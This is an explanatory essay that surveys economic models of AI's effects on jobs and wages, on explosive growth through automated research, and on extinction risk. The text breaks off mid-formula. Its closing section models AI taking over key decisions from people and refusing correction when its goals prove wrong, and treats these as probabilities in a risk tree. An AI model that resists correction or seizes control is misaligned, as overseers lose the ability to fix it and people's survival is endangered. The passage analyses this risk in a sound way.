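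In the model, when the clerk finds a job in a new occupation, such as care assistant, she earns the full wage of that occupation from the first day. In 2030, that wage is about 50 percent more than her former colleagues earn.

### Results for 2030

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
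| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wage, against the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, against the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The substantial scenario would be hard to spot in the headline unemployment rate. Fortune (2026) reports that the American rate was already 4.2 percent in June 2026, when Anthropic's Peter McCrory saw no significant effect from AI. In the extreme scenario, unemployment would be 11.9 percent, higher than the annual peaks after the 2008 financial crisis (just under 10 percent) and during the Covid-19 recession (about 8 percent). Cognitive workers who kept their jobs would earn roughly 6 percent less than in mid-2026, even with the ordinary wage growth the model includes.

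According to the American broadcaster NPR (2026), nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI in the extreme case, and fewer than half of those workers find new jobs. The figures in the table are consistent with this. For every 100 people in the labour force, there are about 13 fewer cognitive jobs in 2030 and about 5 more jobs in other occupations, which leaves 8 people unemployed.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

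Cognitive workers can lose income through lower pay or fewer jobs, and how quickly wages adjust determines the mix. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different adjustment speeds, expressed here as the share of the wage gap that remains after a year.

| Wage gap remaining after a year | 0% (fully flexible) | 50% (standard) | 75% | 90% (very rigid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wage, against the no-AI path | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
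| Wage in other occupations, against the no-AI path | +70.1% | +33.6% | +25.8% | +21.1% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −1.3% | −21.5% | −25.9% | −28.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| GDP, against the no-AI path | +36.6% | +32.4% | +30.5% | +29.2% |

With fully flexible wages, unemployment stays near normal because cognitive workers accept whatever pay keeps them employed. Other occupations then pay nearly three times as much, yet almost nobody switches, because workers in the model quit more often when jobs are easy to find but not when other occupations pay more. In reality, many cognitive workers would retrain if the gap were that large, so the 42 percent fall in their pay is probably too steep.

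With very rigid wages, almost a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed, and the rest earn slightly more than they would have without AI. The group's total earnings (pay multiplied by employment) nevertheless fall less when wages are more rigid. They are about 43 percent below the no-AI path with flexible wages, 31 percent below at the standard setting and 27 percent below with very rigid wages. Tasks substitute poorly for one another, so firms hire few additional cognitive workers when wages fall, and the group loses more from lower pay than it gains from the added jobs. But rigid wages also concentrate the loss on the unemployed and reduce the economy's output.

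The evidence on wage rigidity is mixed. Employers typically reset a worker's base pay about once a year and rarely cut it, which suggests using the 90 percent column. The pay of new hires follows productivity almost one for one, which suggests nearly full flexibility. Korinek and colleagues chose 50 percent because resistance to pay cuts tends to give way under a large, visible shock, as it did in 2009 and 2020. They acknowledge that economists have no agreed value.

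### Compensating the losers

If GDP in 2030 without AI is set at 100, cognitive occupations would earn about 37, other occupations 23 and the owners of capital 40. In the extreme scenario, cognitive occupations earn 31 percent less, a loss of about 12. Other occupations gain about 12, so total wages hardly change, and nearly all of the 32 increase in GDP goes to the owners of capital. A transfer of 12 out of a GDP of 132, or about 9 percent, would hold cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level. That is roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare, the American public pension and health programmes for older people, combined. Funding the transfer entirely from capital income would take about a sixth of that income.

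The loss of 12 and the gain of 32 are both somewhat too large. The loss includes the old salaries of people who have since moved to better-paid occupations, and counting their new pay would cut it to 7 or 8. The gain leaves out wear and tear on the extra machines. They are worth almost two years of GDP, so at the model's depreciation rate of 5 percent, replacing what wears out takes about 10 a year. Even after both corrections, the gain is large enough to compensate cognitive workers with plenty left over.

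Workers may not be compensated. The gains go to whoever owns the data centres, so a government would have to tax those gains and pay them out. A clerk who still has her job would need a top-up of 13 percent, and one without a job would need a whole salary. Korinek and colleagues know of no transfer on this scale in response to technological change. They point to the American regions that lost out to Chinese imports and were mostly never compensated.

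Taxing capital might also discourage some of the investment that produces the gain, but the model includes no such taxes, so it cannot test this. If foreign savers finance much of the building, part of the income leaves the country. Korinek's 2024 summary adds that no effective mechanism exists for compensating losers across borders, which is a bigger problem for countries that lose office work to AI but own few data centres. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) calls sharing the gains widely, rather than stimulating growth, the central challenge.

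The gains may also be too small to share. In the earlier example, from a footnote by Korinek and colleagues, GDP rises by 7.2 percent while labour income falls. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take 84 percent of that GDP gain, compared with about 36 percent in the extreme scenario. The extreme scenario displaces far more people, but compensating them is easier because its AI is much more productive and capital is easier to add.

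### When machines can do every task

Korinek and colleagues' model stops in 2030, when people still do at least 70 percent of today's work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model wages through to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can.

These models divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning the computing power a machine needs for each. Walking over rough ground ranks far above adding up a column of numbers, although people find walking easy. As computing power grows, a frontier moves up the ranking, and machines can do every task below it. New occupations are new combinations of the same small tasks. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, combines drafting, reading and judging a result.

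Long-run wages depend on whether task complexity has an upper limit. Without one, the share of tasks left to people can shrink by some percentage every year and never reach zero, but with one, the automation frontier passes the limit on a definite date and no tasks are left. Korinek (2023) gives the case for a limit: biology bounds the complexity of the human brain, and leading AI models were already close to that complexity by many measures. Even if there is a limit, people may choose to reserve some tasks for humans, such as those of priests and judges. Nobody has measured how tasks are distributed by complexity, so Korinek and Suh run the model with several distributions.

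Workers earn more than machines only while labour is scarce, which in this model means

K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and K/L is the amount of capital per worker, measured in units that each do as much of a task as one person. With one unit of capital per worker, labour stops being scarce when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten units, the threshold is 10/11, about 91 percent. Past this point, the tasks that only people can do no longer keep everyone busy, so some people compete directly with machines and everyone earns what a machine earns. Wages can fall suddenly. In one example with ten units of capital per worker, they climb until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent.

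More capital pushes this point further away, so wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation. With the paper's parameter values, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. If complexity has no limit, the outcome depends on how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks:

- By up to 9 percent a year, wages grow twice as fast as the share shrinks. At 1 percent, the "business as usual" case, they grow by about 2 percent a year.
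- Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them down.
- Above 18 percent, capital can't keep up, and wages collapse and stay low.

In Korinek and Suh's model, if there is a limit to how complex tasks can be, wages eventually collapse however much people save. They simulate full automation after 20 years and after 5. In the 20-year case, wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything. In the 5-year case, they collapse after about three years. With the paper's parameter values, wages bottom out at a little over a third of their starting level, while output grows more than tenfold in twenty years. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages also collapse in that case, but they start to recover around year nine, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

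A government could avoid the collapse by slowing automation. In the 20-year case, holding automation to the pace that is best for wages reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually loses almost all the output that full automation would have allowed.

For simplicity, Korinek and Suh's basic model holds general technology fixed, but the wage floor would rise if AI also sped up innovation. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, concludes that wages may rise or fall under full automation, because workers get a rapidly shrinking share of rapidly growing output. Scarce natural resources would hold wages down. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

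### Falling demand and unequal workers

Both models assume that somebody buys everything the economy can produce. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, this matters most for the occupations that must take in displaced office workers. Pay in those occupations rises 33.6 percent in the extreme scenario, which assumes that demand for their work grows along with GDP. If it doesn't, the displaced office workers have no jobs to move into.

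In the extreme scenario, total wages hold steady and capital income rises by 81 percent. But the income would go to different people, and much of it would be spent on servers instead of restaurant meals. A slump in particular trades and towns therefore seems more likely than a general shortage of income. In slides on the Bank of England's website, Korinek calls interest-rate policy a blunt instrument against that kind of slump and prefers government spending and taxes. Transfers to displaced workers would then help restaurants as well as the workers, by bringing customers back.

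Korinek and Suh's model can't produce a slump. Wages adjust at once, so nobody is unemployed, and a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, the household recovers the lost income as returns on its capital. The model can therefore show that wages would collapse, but not how many people would be poor.

Both basic models also treat workers as more alike than they are. In Korinek and colleagues' model, all cognitive workers earn the same wage, from bank executives to phone staff, and a clerk who becomes a care assistant gets a large raise. They cite studies of past layoffs, which find that people who get new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before, and that those who change occupation lose the most. Treating workers as alike probably also leads the model to understate unemployment. Sales staff, who switch most easily,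 would find new work first, and the people still searching would have worse odds than the average the model uses.

Korinek and Suh address this objection in an extension of their model that gives each worker a skill level, defined as the most complex task she can do. Once machines can do tasks that complex, her wage drops to what a machine earns and her training loses its value. If complexity has no limit, wages at the top can still rise forever, as in the basic model's most hopeful result, while the share of workers earning them keeps shrinking and wages collapse for almost everyone else.

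## When models produce explosive growth and when they do not

AI can do both office work and research. Research makes AI and the rest of the economy more productive, a richer economy can pay for more computers and laboratories, and these produce more research. In one model by Anton Korinek and colleagues, this loop raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030. In another that he co-authored, it can make output infinite within six years. Both models assume that ideas get harder to find, so their results differ because of their other assumptions.

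### How research turns into growth

Semi-endogenous growth theory, in which growth comes from research with diminishing returns, describes the production of ideas with one equation:

growth rate of ideas = ν × R^λ × A^(φ − 1)

*A* is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes the economy. *R* is research input, such as researchers, laboratories and computing time, and ν is a constant that converts research into growth.

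The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling research raises growth by only 41 percent, perhaps because many laboratories run the same experiment.

The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the next one. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep growth constant. If φ is lower, each percentage gain takes more work than the one before. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors estimated in 2020 that 1 − φ is about 3.1 for the American economy. By that estimate, once the stock of ideas has doubled, the same amount of research produces less than an eighth of the earlier growth rate.

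Growth can still stay steady if research expands fast enough to make up for this, which happens when

λ × growth of research = (1 − φ) × growth of ideas

Without AI, research spending in Korinek and colleagues' model grows by 4.8 percent a year. GDP growth accounts for 2 percentage points of that, and the rest comes from research's rising share of GDP. They set λ to 1, and 1 − φ is 2.86 in the units they use, so ideas grow by 4.8 / 2.86, or about 1.7 percent a year. If research spending levelled off, growth in ideas would fall towards zero.

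### From steady growth to a singularity

Now suppose that research input itself rises with the stock of ideas, by γ percent for every 1 percent. This happens if better technology means more AI researchers, or if a richer economy pays for more research. Replacing *R* with A^γ gives

growth rate of ideas = constant × A^(λγ + φ − 1)

The outcome depends on the sign of the combined exponent, λγ + φ − 1. If it is negative, each discovery slows growth down, and growth lasts only if something else, such as a rising population, keeps adding researchers. If it is zero, growth is steady. If it is positive, each discovery speeds growth up, and the stock of ideas reaches infinity on a definite date:

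years until infinity = 1 / (exponent × initial growth rate)

With an exponent of 1 and initial growth of 2 percent a year, the stock of ideas becomes infinite after 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. With an exponent of 0.1, reaching infinity would take 500 years. Growth in an explosive model can therefore look quite ordinary for the lifetime of anyone alive today.

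No real economy can produce infinite output. The date at which the equation gives infinite output only shows when the equation stops being usable, because energy, land or something else it leaves out would have limited output by then.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish this kind of singularity from a milder explosion, in which the growth rate keeps rising but output stays finite at every date. The milder explosion follows if machines take over all production of goods. Suppose each dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year and the economy invests 20 percent of output in more machinery. The stock of machinery then grows by 10 percent a year, before wear and tear. If new ideas raise the output from each dollar of machinery to a dollar a year, the stock grows by 20 percent.

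In the equations of Aghion and colleagues, automating all research while people still make the goods can produce a true singularity if φ is above zero, because research then depends on capital, which grows with the economy. But Bloom and his co-authors estimate φ at about −2. Capital rises by roughly 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in ideas, so the combined exponent is 1 − 3.1 = −2.1, and growth doesn't explode. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude in their review that automating research alone may not transform growth. Automating production would transform growth on its own, because machines could then build more machines.

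Partial automation can be enough if tasks substitute for one another fairly well. With an elasticity of substitution of one, Aghion and colleagues' condition for a singularity comes to

β / [(1 − α)(1 − φ)] > 1

where α is the share of production tasks that machines do and β is the share of research tasks. This version assumes that 1 percent more ideas raises productivity by 1 percent. If α and β are equal, machines need to do only about a third of the tasks when φ is 0.5, but 76 percent of them when 1 − φ is 3.1. (The published proof contained an error, which Philip Trammell found and repaired.)

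If the elasticity is below one, a single wave of automation in research raises the level of ideas but not their long-run growth rate, because human researchers become the scarce input. Continuing automation does raise long-run growth. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human research tasks every year. A fixed staff then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, which, with an elasticity of 0.5, has the same effect as hiring 2 percent more researchers a year. With 1 − φ at 3.1, growth in ideas rises by about 0.65 percentage points and then stays steady.

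The historical case for explosive growth rests on population. For most of history, more food meant more people, who produced more ideas, which in turn produced more food. That loop broke when higher incomes stopped leading to more children. AI could restore it, because an economy can use its output to build more AI workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that semi-endogenous models generally produce explosive growth once labour can accumulate in this way. It also finds that these models explain both pre-industrial growth and the steady growth of recent times relatively well. That fit lends the models some support, but it is little evidence of how well AI will replace people.

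### Why the effect is so small by 2030

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP is about 32 percent above the no-AI path in 2030, or 0.28 in logarithms. Research spending is the same share of GDP on both paths, so it is also 0.28 higher in logarithms. In the long run, each 1 percent of extra research raises the stock of ideas by 1 / 2.86, or 0.35 percent. Multiplying 0.28 by 0.35 gives 0.098, so the economy eventually has about 10 percent more ideas than without AI.

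By 2030 it has only 0.6 percent more. The extra research raises growth in ideas from 1.7 percent a year to about 2.2 percent, and most of it arrives in the last two years of the scenario. Even if research spending then stayed at the higher level relative to the no-AI path, the economy would take about 15 years to get halfway to the 10 percent.

The calculation is sound, but it is much narrower than the phrase "AI speeds up research" suggests. Research in the model uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy, so AI can automate research no further than it automates everything else, including construction and bathing patients. That seems much too pessimistic for software research, which people do almost entirely on computers.

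New ideas in this model make human workers more productive, but they don't automate any tasks or improve the AI systems that do. Korinek and colleagues describe any gains from self-improving AI as hard-coded into the gain per task, one of the model's inputs. A reader who expects AI to improve itself quickly would need to enter a larger gain per task, and the result would appear as cheaper contract reviews instead of new ideas. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect "likely a lower bound".

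### Letting research improve AI

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing feedback. Its model has several research sectors whose discoveries help one another. Better software, for example, helps engineers design better chips. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the research and economic feedbacks are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

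A model that leaves out either feedback loop can miss explosive growth. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software makes AI researchers good enough to find a further 0.7 percent. That leads to another 0.49 percent, and so on, until the improvements level off at a total of about 3.3 percent. Now suppose that each 1 percent improvement also brings in better chips and more money, worth another 0.4 percent. Each round is then 10 percent larger than the one before, so the improvements keep growing, although neither loop could have sustained them alone.

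In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fit to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. People still do nearly all the work outside software, but the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which removes the human bottleneck from the sector where feedback is fastest. Davidson and colleagues also report that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances quickly enough.

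Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* roughly estimates the chance that each loop would keep going by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. It argues that acceleration is even more likely when all the loops operate together. These estimates are judgements, and they aren't independent of the later paper, because they draw on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of that paper's authors.

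The loops also differ in speed. Better software can run on existing computers the day it is finished, while a new chip design needs a factory, which takes years to build. The software loop is therefore the fastest, but Forethought gives it the lowest odds of sustaining itself.

### GATE, from dollars to digital workers

*GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, models the loop from investment to computing power, automation, output and back to investment. It is an integrated assessment model, a type also used to study climate change, which links a technical process to an economy. Users can change its assumptions online.

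The first part of Epoch AI's model converts money into computing power. When Epoch AI built it, an Nvidia H100 chip cost about $30,000 and could perform roughly 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations a year, or 10¹⁸ per dollar. A billion dollars would therefore buy 10²⁷ operations a year at retail prices. Very large purchases cost more per operation because they need cooling, power and networks, and because chip factories can't expand quickly.

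Research then increases the amount of useful computation each dollar buys. Hardware and software each have their own version of the ideas equation, in which research spending is the input and returns can diminish as the technology improves. Doubling software efficiency doubles the useful work done by every existing chip, whereas a more efficient chip design helps only with chips that companies have yet to buy. *GATE* combines both kinds of progress into "effective compute", the number of operations adjusted for software efficiency.

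The second part turns effective compute into automation. Developers use some of it to train AI systems and the rest to run them. A larger training run lets AI do harder tasks, while running the system with more computing power adds "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do. To some extent, one use can replace the other. In an example from Epoch AI, letting a system use 100 times as much computing power on a problem has the same effect as a training run ten times as large. This substitution rarely works beyond a factor of a few thousand, so tasks that are far too hard for a system need a larger training run.

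The third part is a growth model in which AI, people and capital produce output, and a planner divides that output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital. Displaced workers either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce for good. Users can add a fixed resource, such as land, which may slow growth even after machines have taken over most work.

Two assumptions push the model towards fast growth. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much computing power each stage of automation will need and invests accordingly. Real investors don't know this and can't capture all the benefits of their research, so they would probably build less, and later. Epoch AI provides optional settings for both problems. The planner's investment is therefore a better guide to what would be worth doing than to what firms will do.

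The other assumption is that tasks form a simple, fixed list and that AI can do each of them once effective compute is high enough. The model doesn't allow for a shortage of training data to hold AI up, and it doesn't separate out manual tasks, which may need robots as well as computing power. Users can slow growth in the model by raising the amount of compute that full automation requires or by making tasks poorer substitutes for one another. Epoch AI also leaves out all technological progress unrelated to AI, but this omission has the opposite effect, making growth a little too slow.

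### The tasks that hold back the rest

Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves its own intelligence without limit in a finite time. They think even this AI might have only a modest effect on output if production also needs physical tasks that the AI doesn't speed up.

Suppose a laboratory's projects each have ten steps, and each step takes a month of staff time. If AI makes nine of the steps ten times faster, a project takes 1.9 months instead of ten, and the laboratory completes 5.3 times as many projects. If AI makes those nine steps a thousand times faster, the laboratory completes 9.9 times as many. The increase can never exceed tenfold, however good the AI becomes, because the remaining step still takes a month.

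The last step might be an experiment on living cells or the choice of which question to study. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. In a study summarised by Agrawal and colleagues, Benjamin Jones similarly finds that AI able to do many research tasks matters more than AI that is superhuman at a few.

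Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinite productivity in all software tasks would raise GDP by about 2 percent. They prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which makes the gain smaller. At that elasticity, infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than 20 percent.

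Those figures are conservative because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the displaced office workers did nothing. If they moved to other work and produced as much there per dollar of their old pay, the remaining tasks would have 50% more resources. The table shows GDP as a multiple of its starting level in both cases.

| Elasticity between tasks | Displaced workers do nothing | Displaced workers all move to other work |
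|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

The right-hand column is too optimistic, since an accountant who becomes an electrician won't be equally valuable in the new job. Still, even with the lowest elasticity in the table, a gain of 80 percent is a very different prospect from one of 20 percent. The bottleneck rules out infinite output in that row but allows growth far beyond anything a rich country has seen.

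Jones and Tonetti do let workers move in their main model, which automates goods and research together. They fit the model to American history since 1950 and find that growth has come mostly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster. They estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, American businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of their productivity growth through 2023, even if existing machines had improved just as much.

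To measure past automation, the two economists had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They call this a "heroic measurement". If ChatGPT reported twice as much automation as really happened, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate two futures. In one, machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The figures in this table are for the case where the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it.

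| | Like private business | Like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in annual improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Initial fall in the share of tasks left to people, per year | 1.7% | 4% |
| Strength of the feedback (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in income per person at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Eventual outcome | 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |

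Φ measures the whole loop. If output rises by 1 percent, it pays for research and machines that raise output per person by a further Φ percent. Below one, the loop dies down and population growth of *n* percent a year supports long-run growth of

Φ × *n* / (1 − Φ)

With *n* at 1 percent and Φ at 0.95, long-run growth is 19 percent a year. With Φ at 0.90 it would be 9 percent, and with Φ at 1 it would have no limit. Relying on the long-run figure would require knowing Φ far more precisely than the data allow.

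The long-run figure hardly matters for this century. In the private-business simulation, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent above the old trend. Jones and Tonetti also run a version in which machines eventually do everything, which ends in explosive growth, and one in which 3 percent of tasks always need a person, which ends in near stagnation. The two versions are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

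Weak links also slow the explosive case. The formula for years until infinity, with Φ − 1 as the exponent, gives 1 / (1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. In the full simulation, reaching infinity takes nearly 40 years because machines must first take over the remaining human tasks.

The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Charles Jones present the work, finds even the computer case too slow. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine. The post puts the two economists' fastest case at 13 percent in 2040, compared with 9.6 percent in their March 2026 draft, whose numbers they mark as preliminary.

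The structure of Jones and Tonetti's model is a reason to take this objection seriously. In the model, ideas are made from the same goods that people consume, so research can't be automated ahead of the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues assume that it can, with software research 100 percent automated and other sectors 5 percent automated. If AI companies can automate their own research long before work like plumbing is automated, Jones and Tonetti's model will miss the early part of the acceleration. It may still be right about what follows, since factories, building sites and hospitals have to put better AI software to use before it affects most of GDP.

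### What the two camps would have to measure

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the dispute largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. Most of that difference is about the values of a few numbers rather than temperament.

We can learn something about the elasticity of substitution between tasks, especially within research, from laboratory budgets. If AI makes programming much cheaper and laboratories then spend a smaller share of their money on it, the elasticity is below one and the other steps in research are becoming the bottleneck. If the share rises, laboratories are finding ways to replace those steps with more programming. An economy-wide estimate of 0.3 or 0.5 may be a poor guide here, because a software laboratory can redesign its work faster than a hospital can.

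Another is the rate at which tasks pass from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for Φ that depends on this rate. With their values for the other parameters, Φ reaches one when the share of tasks left to people shrinks by about 1.75 percent a year. They estimate that the share in private business shrinks by 1.7 percent a year, just below that threshold, and that it fell from 28 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in 2023. A few years of noticeably faster decline would therefore make growth explosive, at least in this model.

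The camps also need to know how much progress extra research produces. Across the economy, 1 percent more research yields about a third of a percent more progress, but software may be very different. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual way to estimate the figure for software. Once AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. The feedback loop therefore explodes if 1 percent more research has been raising algorithmic efficiency by more than 1 percent, and past growth rates can show whether it has.

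The studies behind *GATE* find that the computing power needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, so algorithms become 1.7 to 2.5 times as efficient each year. If research effort on algorithms grew more slowly than that, the test points to an explosion. But human researchers made those gains while using more and more computers for their experiments. AI researchers sharing a fixed number of computers might be unable to test most of their ideas.

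A thousand copies of an AI researcher working for a day also may not be able to do what one could do in a thousand days, because some experiments can't start until others have finished. This means a lower λ in the ideas equation, and Epoch AI argues that it could delay a singularity.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists quantities that economists still have to measure, including the return to research when growth is not steady. Existing estimates come mostly from decades in which research grew by a few percent a year. Nobody has measured what happens to λ and φ when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold in a year or two.

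## How catastrophic risk enters the models

Models of explosive growth generally assume that AI stays under control. But many AI researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone, either because someone uses it to design a weapon such as a virus or because an AI system pursues its own goals. Economists model this risk with tools they already use for road safety and pandemics.

### Welfare with a chance of extinction

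An economist values a future by adding up, over all its years,

discount factor × chance that humanity is still alive × utility

Utility is the benefit people get from what they consume. A depression lowers it for some years, until consumption recovers. Extinction reduces it to zero permanently, so a 1 percent chance of extinction tomorrow lowers the expected value of the entire future by 1 percent. Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and politician, uses a formula that values extinction risk this way in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

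The discount factor makes later benefits count for less. At 3 percent a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today. Leigh points out that a 5 percent rate, applied to lives, would make Christopher Columbus worth more than all eight billion people now alive.

To compare survival with money, economists use the value of a statistical life. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies use roughly this figure to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure applies only to small risks, because few people would accept certain death in exchange for $10 million.

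### Jones's case for spending on safety

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than American GDP per person of about $85,000. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, concludes that if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending about 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. The calculation counts only people alive today. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

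The $100,000 is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should spend depends on how far the money lowers it, so Jones adds an equation for that. With his baseline numbers, it comes to

extinction risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(years of GDP spent)

In Jones's model, the risk starts at 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent. Jones finds that the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. He then changes one assumption at a time.

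| Assumption (baseline value) | Lower value | Best spending, share of GDP | Higher value | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes (50%) | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
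| Years until the danger (10) | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |
| Future generations counted (none) | – | – | one | 29.5% |

Counting future generations changes the optimal amount to spend on reducing the risk more than any other assumption. When Jones adds one future generation the same size as today's population, optimal spending nearly doubles. It falls most if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It also falls if spending is very effective, because less money is then needed.

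Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random parameter values, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending on mitigation averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages are too high for the value of life that Jones assumes. After allowing for discounting and for people having fewer years left when the danger arrives, he values removing all the removable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. This happens because the model counts ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk but only one year when calculating the fall in consumption. If all ten years are counted in both, optimal spending is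 zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 5 percent of GDP.

With Jones's other baseline values, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. In the survey of AI researchers that he cites, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At a 5 percent risk, the optimal spending would be about 8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. In a rough recalculation of the simulations, some spending is optimal in only about 15 percent of runs when risks range up to 2 percent, and in about half when they range up to 10 percent. Jones's claim that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most cases, without counting future generations, doesn't hold for the risks he treats as his baseline.

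### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Jones takes the arrival of AI for granted. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider whether a benevolent planner would develop transformative AI at all. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) Their scenarios branch at four points:

- Transformative AI arrives, with probability p₁.
- It takes over the most important decisions from people, with probability p₂.
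- Its goals conflict with human survival from the start, with probability p₃.
- If its goals are good at first, it refuses correction when they later turn out to be wrong, with probability p₄.

Humanity dies out, or permanently loses control of its future, with probability

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, this comes to about 19 percent. The AI could cause a catastrophe without being hostile. It might pursue a definition of human welfare that leaves out something vital, such as fresh water. It might let the side effects of rapid growth build up, or stop working after people come to depend on it.

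Growiec and Prettner assume that slow human decisions hold growth to 1.75 percent a year unless AI takes over, after which it could reach 30 percent. If growth of 30 percent were possible with people in charge, the planner would have no reason to accept the danger of a takeover.

How much danger the planner accepts depends on the utility function:

utility = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

*C* is consumption and θ measures risk aversion. At θ = 1, where the formula becomes a logarithm, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At θ = 2, utility has a ceiling, and every doubling halves the distance to it. People near the ceiling would therefore gain little from further growth, but could still lose nearly everything by dying. Any θ above 1 produces a ceiling, and Growiec and Prettner prefer such values because most studies of individual behaviour find them.

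Suppose the AI either kills everyone at once or brings 30 percent growth forever. The planner goes ahead if the chance of extinction is below

1 − (welfare without the takeover / welfare with a safe takeover)

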